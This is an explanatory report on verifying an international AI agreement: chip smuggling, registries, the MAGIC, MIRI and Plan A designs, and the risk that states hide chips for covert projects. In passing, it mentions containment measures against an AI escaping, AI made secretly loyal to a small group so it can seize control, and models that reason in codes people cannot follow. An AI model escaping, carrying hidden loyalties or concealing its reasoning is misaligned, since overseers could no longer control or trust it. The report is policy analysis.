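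The smuggled chips are only about 3% of the world stock, so a tracking system could follow 97% of chips correctly and still be badly wrong about China, the country that matters most. If China declared 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, American officials could not tell from these estimates whether that was all of them or less than half.

The smuggling methods were often crude. In one American case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". In another, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two associates over servers worth $2.5 billion, alleging that they deceived auditors with dummy servers and fabricated documents. Trade statistics can expose some of the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.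 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Nvidia long denied that there was a smuggling problem. On 1 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted for the first time that Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China (The Irish Times, *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*, 2026). Two days later he told a Senate committee that the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation, after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies doing so.

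This smuggling record is strong evidence against trusting paperwork. It is weaker evidence about a registry with inspections, because nobody was running one. Most of these chips left the factory legally, and no official had to see them again. Dummy servers might fool an auditor who counts boxes, but they would not fool one who requires each chip to authenticate with its own key, unless the smugglers had also extracted the keys. The more serious worry is that under an agreement, the party hiding chips might be the government that runs the customs service, whereas these smugglers were private.

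### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without bringing them into China. The House Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so this is roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. Alibaba, another Chinese technology company, was reportedly training its Qwen models in south-east Asian data centres.

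When the committee described these arrangements in spring 2026, American law did not restrict them. A perfect registry would not have revealed them either, because registries record chips' owners and locations, and every chip was where its owner said it was. An agreement also depends on who is using the chips and for what, so cloud companies would have to identify their large customers, much as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme, the US government cannot know how China uses compute. A customer could still divide a large job among several providers, so the providers would have to compare records.

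### China's own chips

The supply chain is least useful to inspectors for tracking chips that China makes for itself. China currently makes few of them. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines because the Dutch government, at American urging, has kept them out of China since 2019. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Memory also limits production. The House Select Committee cites an October 2025 estimate that China's own HBM production in 2026 would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, each roughly comparable to an H100. Even if each one counted as a full H100, that year's output would be about a seventh of Broadcom's TPU shipments in a single quarter. Imported or stockpiled memory could raise the Chinese figure.

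Chinese firms have been finding ways to make chips without the machines they can't buy. They spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, much of it on older lithography machines that the rules still allowed. Some factories have upgraded these machines using second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, written in early 2025, concluded that export controls could slow Huawei and SMIC but not stop them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that poor software also holds Chinese chips back, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

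An agreement depends less on the size of this production than on whether anyone outside China can count it. Foreign suppliers know roughly how many machines they have sold, and the number of machines limits how many wafers Chinese factories can process. The number of working chips is much less certain. The House Select Committee cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips are usable, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's latest. The same wafers could yield four times as many working chips at 20% as at 5%. Narrowing that range would require inspections inside SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, which only Beijing can allow.

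### American rules in December 2026

American chip export policy has changed repeatedly. The first controls, in October 2022, limited a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power but slower connections. It sold them legally in China for a year, until the US government tightened the rules. According to CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling in that period because the legal chips were nearly as good. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to license sales of the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, case by case, with caps on volume. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and the newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

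In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step against remote access, with a rule aimed at Chinese firms that rent clusters large enough to train advanced models. Congress is considering more. As of 4 December, according to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. None of them was yet law:

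- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips overseas.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and require companies to get American permission before servicing restricted machines.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

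Of these, the Chip Security Act comes closest to a chip registry, but it leaves the method open. The options include inspections, companies' own statements, and signals from the chip, which would provide very different levels of assurance. Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that they could implement its measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

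In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

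### Control by one side and verification by both

The Chip Security Act covers chips that go abroad, so it would give the US government more information about chips in countries such as Malaysia but give the Chinese government none about chips in the United States. That is reasonable for an export control, which one government imposes on another without its consent. An agreement would have to satisfy both governments, so it would also have to cover chips in the United States, which has the larger stock to inspect.

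Export controls can partly succeed. If smugglers supply a third of China's compute, the controls have still made chips scarcer and more expensive there. Leaks do more damage to an agreement, because even a modest unexplained stock of chips may destroy each side's confidence in the other.

American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check where a chipmaking machine in China has ended up. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the visitors. Under export controls, a refusal proves little because China never agreed to the rules. A treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate.

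Both sides would also have to trust the tools. China would probably not accept location software that an American company wrote for American audits, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese design. Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties examine chip designs together and test finished chips for backdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so their confidence about new chips is justified only if the two governments have already solved that problem.

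Export controls partly support an agreement, because keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must join. But they also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and the more it succeeds, the less an agreement can rely on ASML and TSMC.

For now, physical access can make up for much of the missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, seal doors and install cameras without waiting for more secure processors. Scher and Thiergart considered this approach technically feasible in 2024, provided governments were willing to let inspectors in.

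## What would pooling the chips in a shared project add?

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a data centre still do not know what the chips are doing. Suppose they find 5,000 H100s that a company has declared are running a chatbot. The company could secretly use them to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to measure power and network traffic continuously, or read records that the company regards as trade secrets.

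Pooling would make it easier for the other parties to catch a defector. If an agreement let only the shared project hold more than a few AI chips, 5,000 H100s found outside it would be a breach, even if they were switched off in a warehouse. The other parties would not have to prove what the owner meant to do with them. They might also get more warning, because a government has to gather chips before it can train anything on them. A defector would also have fewer chips to start with, so pooling should raise the chance of catching a covert project and lower its chance of success.

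Applied strictly, the rule would also transfer to the project the chips that run every large commercial AI service. Three published designs avoid this in different ways, and only one includes a shared project.

### Three designs

MAGIC, the consortium that Conjecture proposed, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would have a monopoly on large training runs but not on chips. Members would order cloud companies to block any run above a limit, which the plan suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Conjecture expects this to need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host. Members would also build a "chip directory" and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, argues that a global cap on compute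 would let MAGIC do its research without racing.

Under MAGIC, commercial chips would stay with their owners, so inspectors would lose most of the benefit of pooling. Someone would still have to know what each cloud company's machines were doing. Cloud companies can report on their customers, but they are unreliable at reporting on their own government, which could order them to keep quiet.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has no shared project, yet it regulates possession of chips much more tightly. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find, register and move these groups. After that, they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips again, and they could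 not spread them over more sites than inspectors could monitor.

The draft would also ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Developers could add at most 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty. Many such models can already be downloaded by anyone, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it can stop large modifications. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site.

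The chip limit and the training limits support each other. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors can therefore largely ignore how small, isolated clusters are used. They would still have to tell training from inference inside the declared sites. *Article VII*, an online version of the treaty's rules on monitoring chips from If Anyone Builds It, lists ways to do this, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. Inspectors could also rerun a declared job on their own machines to check the operator's description.

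The draft requires governments to find old chips as well as track new ones. MIRI argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even though a registry of new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is just as useful to a cheater when it makes up 0.1% of the world total as when it makes up 1%.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, is the most permissive of the three. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to it, the United States and China could trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. These and all new chips would go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train models there and use them commercially. Each government would regulate its own companies, but both would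 keep to the same limit on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's creators conceded that beyond open research and a mutual threat to destroy compute, nations would "just have to muddle through".

| | MAGIC | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips? | The project holds its own; cloud companies and other owners keep the rest | Existing owners, in monitored sites; small clusters may stay elsewhere | Companies, in licensed sites that the other side audits |
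| Who may train large models? | Only the shared project | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from approved exceptions such as medical uses | Companies, up to a shared capability ceiling |
| What counts as a breach? | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the project | An undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or a run that breaks the training limits | Large numbers of chips outside licensed sites, or AI above the ceiling |

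Plan A's capability ceiling is the hardest of these limits to check. MIRI's team would also have preferred to limit what models can do, but chose to limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under a ceiling like this, a company could break the rules by accident, and a government could claim that a deliberate breach was an accident.

### Defection from inside

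Whoever controls the territory around a shared project can seize it. Conjecture therefore proposes a neutral site, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host may have less reason to seize the machines, but it might not be able to stop a great power from taking them.

Pooling the chips also makes seizing them more rewarding. Suppose the site held two million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world stock in early 2026. Whoever seized it in working order could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about two weeks. The other members would notice immediately, so deterrence would depend entirely on what they could do in those two weeks.

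Under the MIRI draft, each country's chips would remain within its own jurisdiction, so a government could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The draft acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. It relies on diplomatic pressure and sanctions to deal with those, and then on other means of disrupting the work. Consolidation is supposed to help here too, because a few large sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A government has less reason to break the agreement if it expects to lose its data centres as soon as it does.

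An insider could also steal a finished model, which is far smaller than the machines that trained it. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. It would also fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster of such chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. A cluster that small could run only a few copies, but the thief would not have to pay for training, the most expensive step.

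Conjecture's proposed defences include computers isolated from the internet, biometric locks and monitoring of the scientists' private lives. Plan A would limit each data centre's outside connection so much that sending out a model would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. These measures are meant to keep an AI from escaping, but they would also hinder anyone trying to steal one. They would be less useful if the guards worked for the thief's government, so each side would need its own people at the exits of the other's facilities.

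The MIRI draft deals with theft differently, by trying to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. An exclusive project that builds advanced AI creates this problem for its members.

Stopping scientists from taking methods home is harder still. MAGIC's staff would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and contracts that barred them from similar work after they left. But a government that wanted a returning scientist's knowledge would be unlikely to prosecute her for sharing it. Some of the methods would be dangerous in themselves. To rely less on opaque models, MAGIC might look for ways to get the same capability from smaller models. Conjecture warns that if these methods got out, others could use them to make the largest existing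 models much more capable. The project would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

The Manhattan Project, which Conjecture cites as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets, is a poor example for an international one. About 130,000 people worked on it in secrecy, which kept most of the world ignorant for a few years but did not keep the knowledge from a hostile power or a former partner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British delegation, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. After Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, British veterans of Los Alamos helped their own country build a bomb, which it tested in 1952.

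Plan A largely gives up on keeping methods secret. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Publication removes the advantage of spying on the other side's methods, but it also gives every covert project access to the new algorithms, so the plan depends heavily on keeping hidden stocks of chips small.

### Putting each side's chips within the other's reach

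Plan A addresses the risk of seizure by giving each side the means to destroy the other's chips. As Tom Davidson describes it for Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either side broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy its rival's data centres. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

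A government that shut inspectors out of its data centres would then risk losing the data centres, and the two sides would not need a neutral host that both trusted. Finding willing hosts might be difficult, though. In thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one critic doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were put there because the United States could easily destroy them. thezvi thinks voters might accept them if the economic benefits were large enough.

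Davidson is generally sympathetic to Plan A but sees three problems with the threat. One is that detection might take days, which could be too long if AI were improving very fast. By then the defector might have copied its models and methods elsewhere, to use in the race to rebuild.

A second is that the defector could prepare for the attack by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupting the other side's forces and flying in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centres. More participants would complicate matters. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would probably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then stop a European breakout only with China's help, and could not stop one that China had joined.

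Davidson worries most that a government might decide not to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. Here, fear of retaliation would protect the side that cheated, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, or the rival would soon replace the data centres. By that stage of the scenario, Davidson expects this to mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

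The threat is also more credible against China than against the United States. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's active compute and China has 20%. Of the chips that countries keep in storage, safe from destruction, the United States has 80% and China 8%. If the United States cheated and China carried out the threat, the American advantage in compute would grow from less than twofold to tenfold, leaving China in a worse position in the race that followed. The United States would have no such reason to hesitate if China cheated.

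Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's computing power. Governments would also have to trust AI with that decision while limiting AI because they did not trust it.

### If the deal collapses

An agreement can end even if nobody breaks it, as most arms control treaties eventually do. If that happened under Plan A, both sides would have far more compute than when they signed.

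The plan slows the development of better algorithms from about 2030 while the number of chips keeps growing. Davidson calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The main danger is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

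Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". The published but forbidden algorithms add to the danger, since a defector could start using them at once. Together, the chips and algorithms make a collapse more dangerous. They also make it more likely, because each side knows that the other could win within days and may be tempted to move first. In Gan's model of a pause, warning time similarly shrinks as the stock of chips grows.

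How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up could add little risk. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the deal could create the danger its signatories wanted to avoid.

The AI Futures Project's answer, according to thezvi, relies partly on mutual compute destruction, which, if it worked, would remove most of the compute available for an intelligence explosion. A reader of Forethought's post raised a different objection, that research is not limited by compute alone. If an experiment takes a week, more chips will not make it finish sooner, so compressing a year's progress into a day would require a way around almost every such delay. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 600. But a tenfold speedup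 would still compress a year's progress into about five weeks, which is very little time for two governments to detect a breach, agree on what it means and respond.

Davidson's alternative is to freeze chip production and let algorithms improve slowly. This would leave fewer chips that could be used for a sudden advance in AI. It would also be easier to reverse, because governments could later decide to build more chips but would be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres they had already built. The MIRI draft considers going further by also dismantling existing chips and the supply chain. It estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, but its plan keeps the chips because people would still want to use current AI.

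A freeze has two drawbacks. Better algorithms are likely to leak to covert projects, while chips are not. Adding compute may also be a safer way to make AI more capable, because developers can run large models that reason in readable text, whereas smaller models might need to reason in internal codes that people cannot follow. Davidson leans towards a freeze but is unsure.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years "on its own" in many possible futures. This is close to claiming that compute governance alone is enough, at least for a time. The commenter gave no calculation for the estimate, which depends on how quickly algorithms would improve without new chips.

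If a shared project broke up, its members would have to divide the chips when they no longer trusted each other, and whoever controlled the building that housed them would have a strong advantage in the negotiations.

### One project instead of several

An exclusive project also means that nobody else is developing advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their AGI efforts into one project. This rough research note tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Some of the reasoning also applies to an international project, but the two kinds of project differ most in their effect on racing.

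A single Western project would end the race among American companies but might intensify the one with China. Combining the West's compute could increase the American lead and so allow more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own efforts, trying harder to steal Western models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. An international project that included China would remove much of the reason for this reaction, but only while China and the United States each believed that the project was not secretly serving the other's interests. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and want to appear responsible. Any single project would lose that benefit.

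Forethought finds that merging projects would make models harder to steal, because a single project has fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them. But the models would also be more valuable to thieves, so the project would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects merging to help more against weak thieves than against China. In an international project, Chinese and American staff would both work inside it, so the most capable thieves would not need to break in. The project might still keep its models away from terrorists and smaller states, but it would protect its members less from each other.

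Forethought is most concerned that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose misconduct. A small group could more easily build AI that was secretly loyal to them and, in the worst case, use it to seize permanent control. Rules could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful.

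International control would help with part of this. A purely American project would answer to one president, whereas an international one could require both Washington and Beijing to approve important decisions, as the MIRI draft does for its governing council. A coup within one government would then not be enough to take over the project legally. But the international project would have no rival. If one member or a faction of the staff gained control, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist with, whereas a captured Western project would at least face a Chinese competitor.

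A single laboratory creates these dangers, but the MIRI draft and Plan A show that an agreement can gather chips in monitored places without one. The rule that large stocks of chips may exist only in those places helps inspectors, whoever does the research there. A single laboratory could still reduce competition over the work the agreement allows. Under Plan A, companies would keep competing beneath the ceiling, and each would have reason to press its government to interpret the ceiling generously.

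## How far could a project on hidden chips get?

A government that means to cheat will try to keep some chips back, no matter how an agreement gathers the world's chips. The danger depends on how many it can hide, how fast it can make progress with them and how long it has before someone finds them.

The AI Futures Project estimated how far a project on hidden chips could get under Plan A by combining a model of secret data centres with a model of AI progress. It assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States enforces the deal competently. On these assumptions, it concluded with 80% confidence that China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal begins without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation.

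In the scenario, the world stock of AI chips is about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the stock of early 2026. With that total, the interval for hidden chips is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In the branch where China runs a covert project, the project has about 500,000. The model's median was at one point 1.5 million, before any allowance for detection. Astral Codex Ten's explanation of the plan uses 1.5% of the total, or 3 million.

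Members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, though they think more work could improve the estimates a good deal. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a team member named Halstead led this modelling, and the project was still revising its supplements in late September 2026. Figures may therefore differ between versions.

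The estimate also depends on what counts as evidence and on how well the United States does its job. American officials might suspect a covert project long before they had unambiguous evidence. On the other hand, smugglers had moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world stock, more than twice the top of the interval, although no treaty inspectors were looking for the chips. If China kept them all and declared none, it would already have more than the 500,000 in the scenario. They would be at least three years old by 2029, and American investigators already know about some of them. Even so, 500,000 looks like a cautious guess at what a determined government could hide.

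### What half a million chips could do

Running at 40% of their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 500,000 H100-equivalents perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP over a year.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project in the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run at the time of writing and 10,000 times GPT-4's, which implies about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The hidden chips could therefore do about 16 times as much training in a year as that largest run required. They would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than an hour and a half.

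A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly the size projected for the largest runs of late 2026.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 83 minutes | 2 months |
| 1,500,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 28 minutes | 19 days |

These times are optimistic for the cheater because they assume that every chip works on a single training run without interruption, as if all the chips were in one well-connected building.

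The 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the covert project could perform in a year is small by the standards of the scenario. About 100 million of the 200 million chips in the open are doing AI research and development, and they could do the same amount of computation in under two days. The training run that Epoch AI thought possible for an American national project would take the covert project 32 years.

### Experiments and copies

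A covert project needs chips for more than its main training run. Researchers usually test ideas by training small models, and many of those ideas don't work. If AI systems do some of the research, they also need chips to run on. A chip doing one of these jobs isn't available for the others.

The limit on copies of an AI is easier to calculate. Since 16 H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model, 500,000 hidden chips that did nothing else could hold about 31,000 copies, while the 100 million research chips in the open could hold more than six million. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, so both sides would have more AI workers than copies, but the open side would still have about 200 times as many. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) treats a chip's processing speed as a strong proxy for its usefulness in both training and inference, so the ratio should be roughly right for both. The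 difference matters most once AI can do most AI research, because the number of researchers then depends on the number of chips.

Before that point, a shortage of chips might hold back research less than expected. MIRI cites early evidence that developers produced and tested about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. A project with 500,000 chips could run about 31,000 experiments of that size at once. A shortage of researchers to design the experiments and interpret the results would limit the project long before a shortage of chips did.

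The shortage is more serious when researchers need to check that an idea still works at a large scale. A test run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all 500,000 chips for about six days. With 10,000 chips, it would take more than nine months. The project could try to run these tests on declared chips under an innocent description, but MIRI's treaty would make this risky. Operators would have to report any training above 10²² FLOP and hand over the code. Inspectors would compare the code with a list of approved techniques, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

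All this slows a covert project, but how much is very uncertain. One reader calculated from the scenario that China's covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it. Astral Codex Ten also reports that a cheater with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

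The direction of this argument is convincing, but its numbers depend heavily on how progress scales with compute. If progress were proportional to compute, a project with 200 times fewer chips would take 200 years to do one year's work. The AI Futures Project's fivefold speedup for ten times the compute would imply about 40 years. The reader's date implies about 14. The covert project would probably make up some of the lost time by using methods that other developers had to publish. It could also find a much more efficient method of its own, in which case even the 14-year estimate might be far too high.

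### A growing rival or a stopped one

Under Plan A, the declared stock of chips keeps growing after the deal begins. Half a million hidden chips would equal 0.25% of a declared stock of 200 million, but only 0.025% of two billion. The AI Futures Project wants this growth because chips, unlike methods, don't leak to covert projects. A covert project would fall further behind every year unless it found much better methods.

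A member of the AI Futures Project gave the example of a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips. These would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but they might in a long shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, because the project would have no competitors to keep up with. By 2040 in this example, governments have dismantled the chip supply chain, people have learned to live without computers, and talks on how to restart AI progress safely have stalled. Meanwhile, the covert project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The team member did not consider this a decisive objection to a shutdown, which they thought might be as good as Plan A or better.

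How soon a cheat could take the lead depends on when the halt begins. People could keep using existing models, so a covert project would have to surpass those. If the largest had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 500,000 hidden chips could match that in two months. If the race had continued until models took 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same chips would need 32 years using the same methods. The cheat could shorten this by building on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. A late halt would therefore mean that a cheat had more capable models to surpass, but also that there were more chips to hide and more capable AI to help with the research.

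MIRI, which supports a halt, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Governments might hide some chips before the agreement, or buy gaming processors and modify them, although MIRI thinks inspectors would be quite likely to notice the purchases. The threat would be much smaller at the lower end of the range, where a covert project would need eight years for one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

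MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how long they last. One supporter of dismantling the chip supply chain believed that most fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year and the cheat could not replace them, 500,000 chips would fall to about 54,000 after ten years. A tenfold improvement in methods would roughly cancel this loss, and a hundredfold improvement would leave the project about ten times as capable as when it started. The hidden project would therefore weaken over time only if the agreement also slowed the discovery of better methods.

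The hidden stock might shrink in other ways. Another reader of the scenario suggested that new leaders might disclose what their predecessors had hidden, owners might sell chips to a buy-back scheme, and intelligence agencies would have more years to search for hidden chips. If so, a long halt could end with far fewer chips in the world, which would slow any later race.

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite practical conclusion from hidden chips. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, one reason not to delay too long is that a covert project may be slowly catching up. The two governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

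Supporters of a halt also point out that a cheat who built a more capable AI would still have to defeat the other side. In a world with few chips and robots, the cheat would first have to build factories, machines and weapons, which other governments could see and bomb. Under Plan A, huge data centres and a large robot economy would already exist, and a secretly developed AI might help its owner take control of some of them. Managed growth therefore makes a covert project less likely to get ahead than a halt would, but it could make getting ahead more valuable.

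Private groups could also cheat during a halt. One reader asked MIRI how its treaty would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence with chips that nobody else was allowed to use. MIRI replied that legal demand for chips would stay strong, because people could still run existing models, and that few people know how to develop leading AI systems. Cost is another obstacle, since 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. The threat of a project of the size that worries the AI Futures Project therefore comes mainly from states.

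During a long halt, governments would also know less and less about what a hidden project could do. One suggestion is to run a supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as a cheat might have and see how far it gets. MIRI has mixed feelings about this. It resembles the tests in which companies pay people to attack their own computer systems, but it would mean deliberately doing the research the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI argues that if governments could do that research safely, they would not need a halt.

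### How long could it stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project says that by 2040 in its scenario, both governments are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can check AI systems without revealing the systems' secrets. Without these tools, the project still thinks the other side would very probably find a site with 500,000 chips, but it is less sure. A team member put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds if AI development paused at the level of top human experts. An agreement that relied on compute governance alone could not use lie detectors to question officials.

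Other estimates are also judgements, and none gives a time by which discovery should happen. The supporter of dismantling the supply chain put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a cheat who spreads training over many sites. The United States or China could inspect any site it suspected, and traces there might lead inspectors to the rest of the network. MIRI concludes that such an operation is "highly unlikely" to stay secret.

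Time has a large effect, however. If inspectors have the same chance of finding a project each year, its chances of staying hidden are:

| Chance of discovery per year | Still hidden after 2 months | After 2 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 10% | 98% | 81% | 23% |
| 20% | 96% | 64% | 4% |

Inspectors with a 10% chance per year of discovering a covert project would catch about three-quarters of projects that took 14 years, but only 2% of those that took two months. A 70% chance of discovery over ten years corresponds to about 11% per year. The case for Plan A therefore does not require excellent detection if a covert project would need more than a decade. If a cheater needed only a few months to take the lead during a halt, the same inspectors would almost always be too late.

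The chance of discovery would not stay constant. A hidden project is probably easiest to find while it is moving chips and fitting out buildings, so one that survived its first year might be harder to find afterwards. In that case the figures for 14 years are too optimistic about detection. But each additional year also gives employees more time to change their minds and talk.

Half a million H100s would also be hard to hide because they would draw about 500 megawatts, far too much for an inconspicuous building. The cheater could divide them among 50 sites, each with 10,000 chips and drawing about 10 megawatts. If inspectors had only a 1% chance of finding any particular site in a year, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 50, and a single site would be a violation in itself.

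### What secret nuclear programmes suggest

Governments have been looking for secret nuclear weapons programmes for decades, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and national intelligence services have kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the time since the Cold War.

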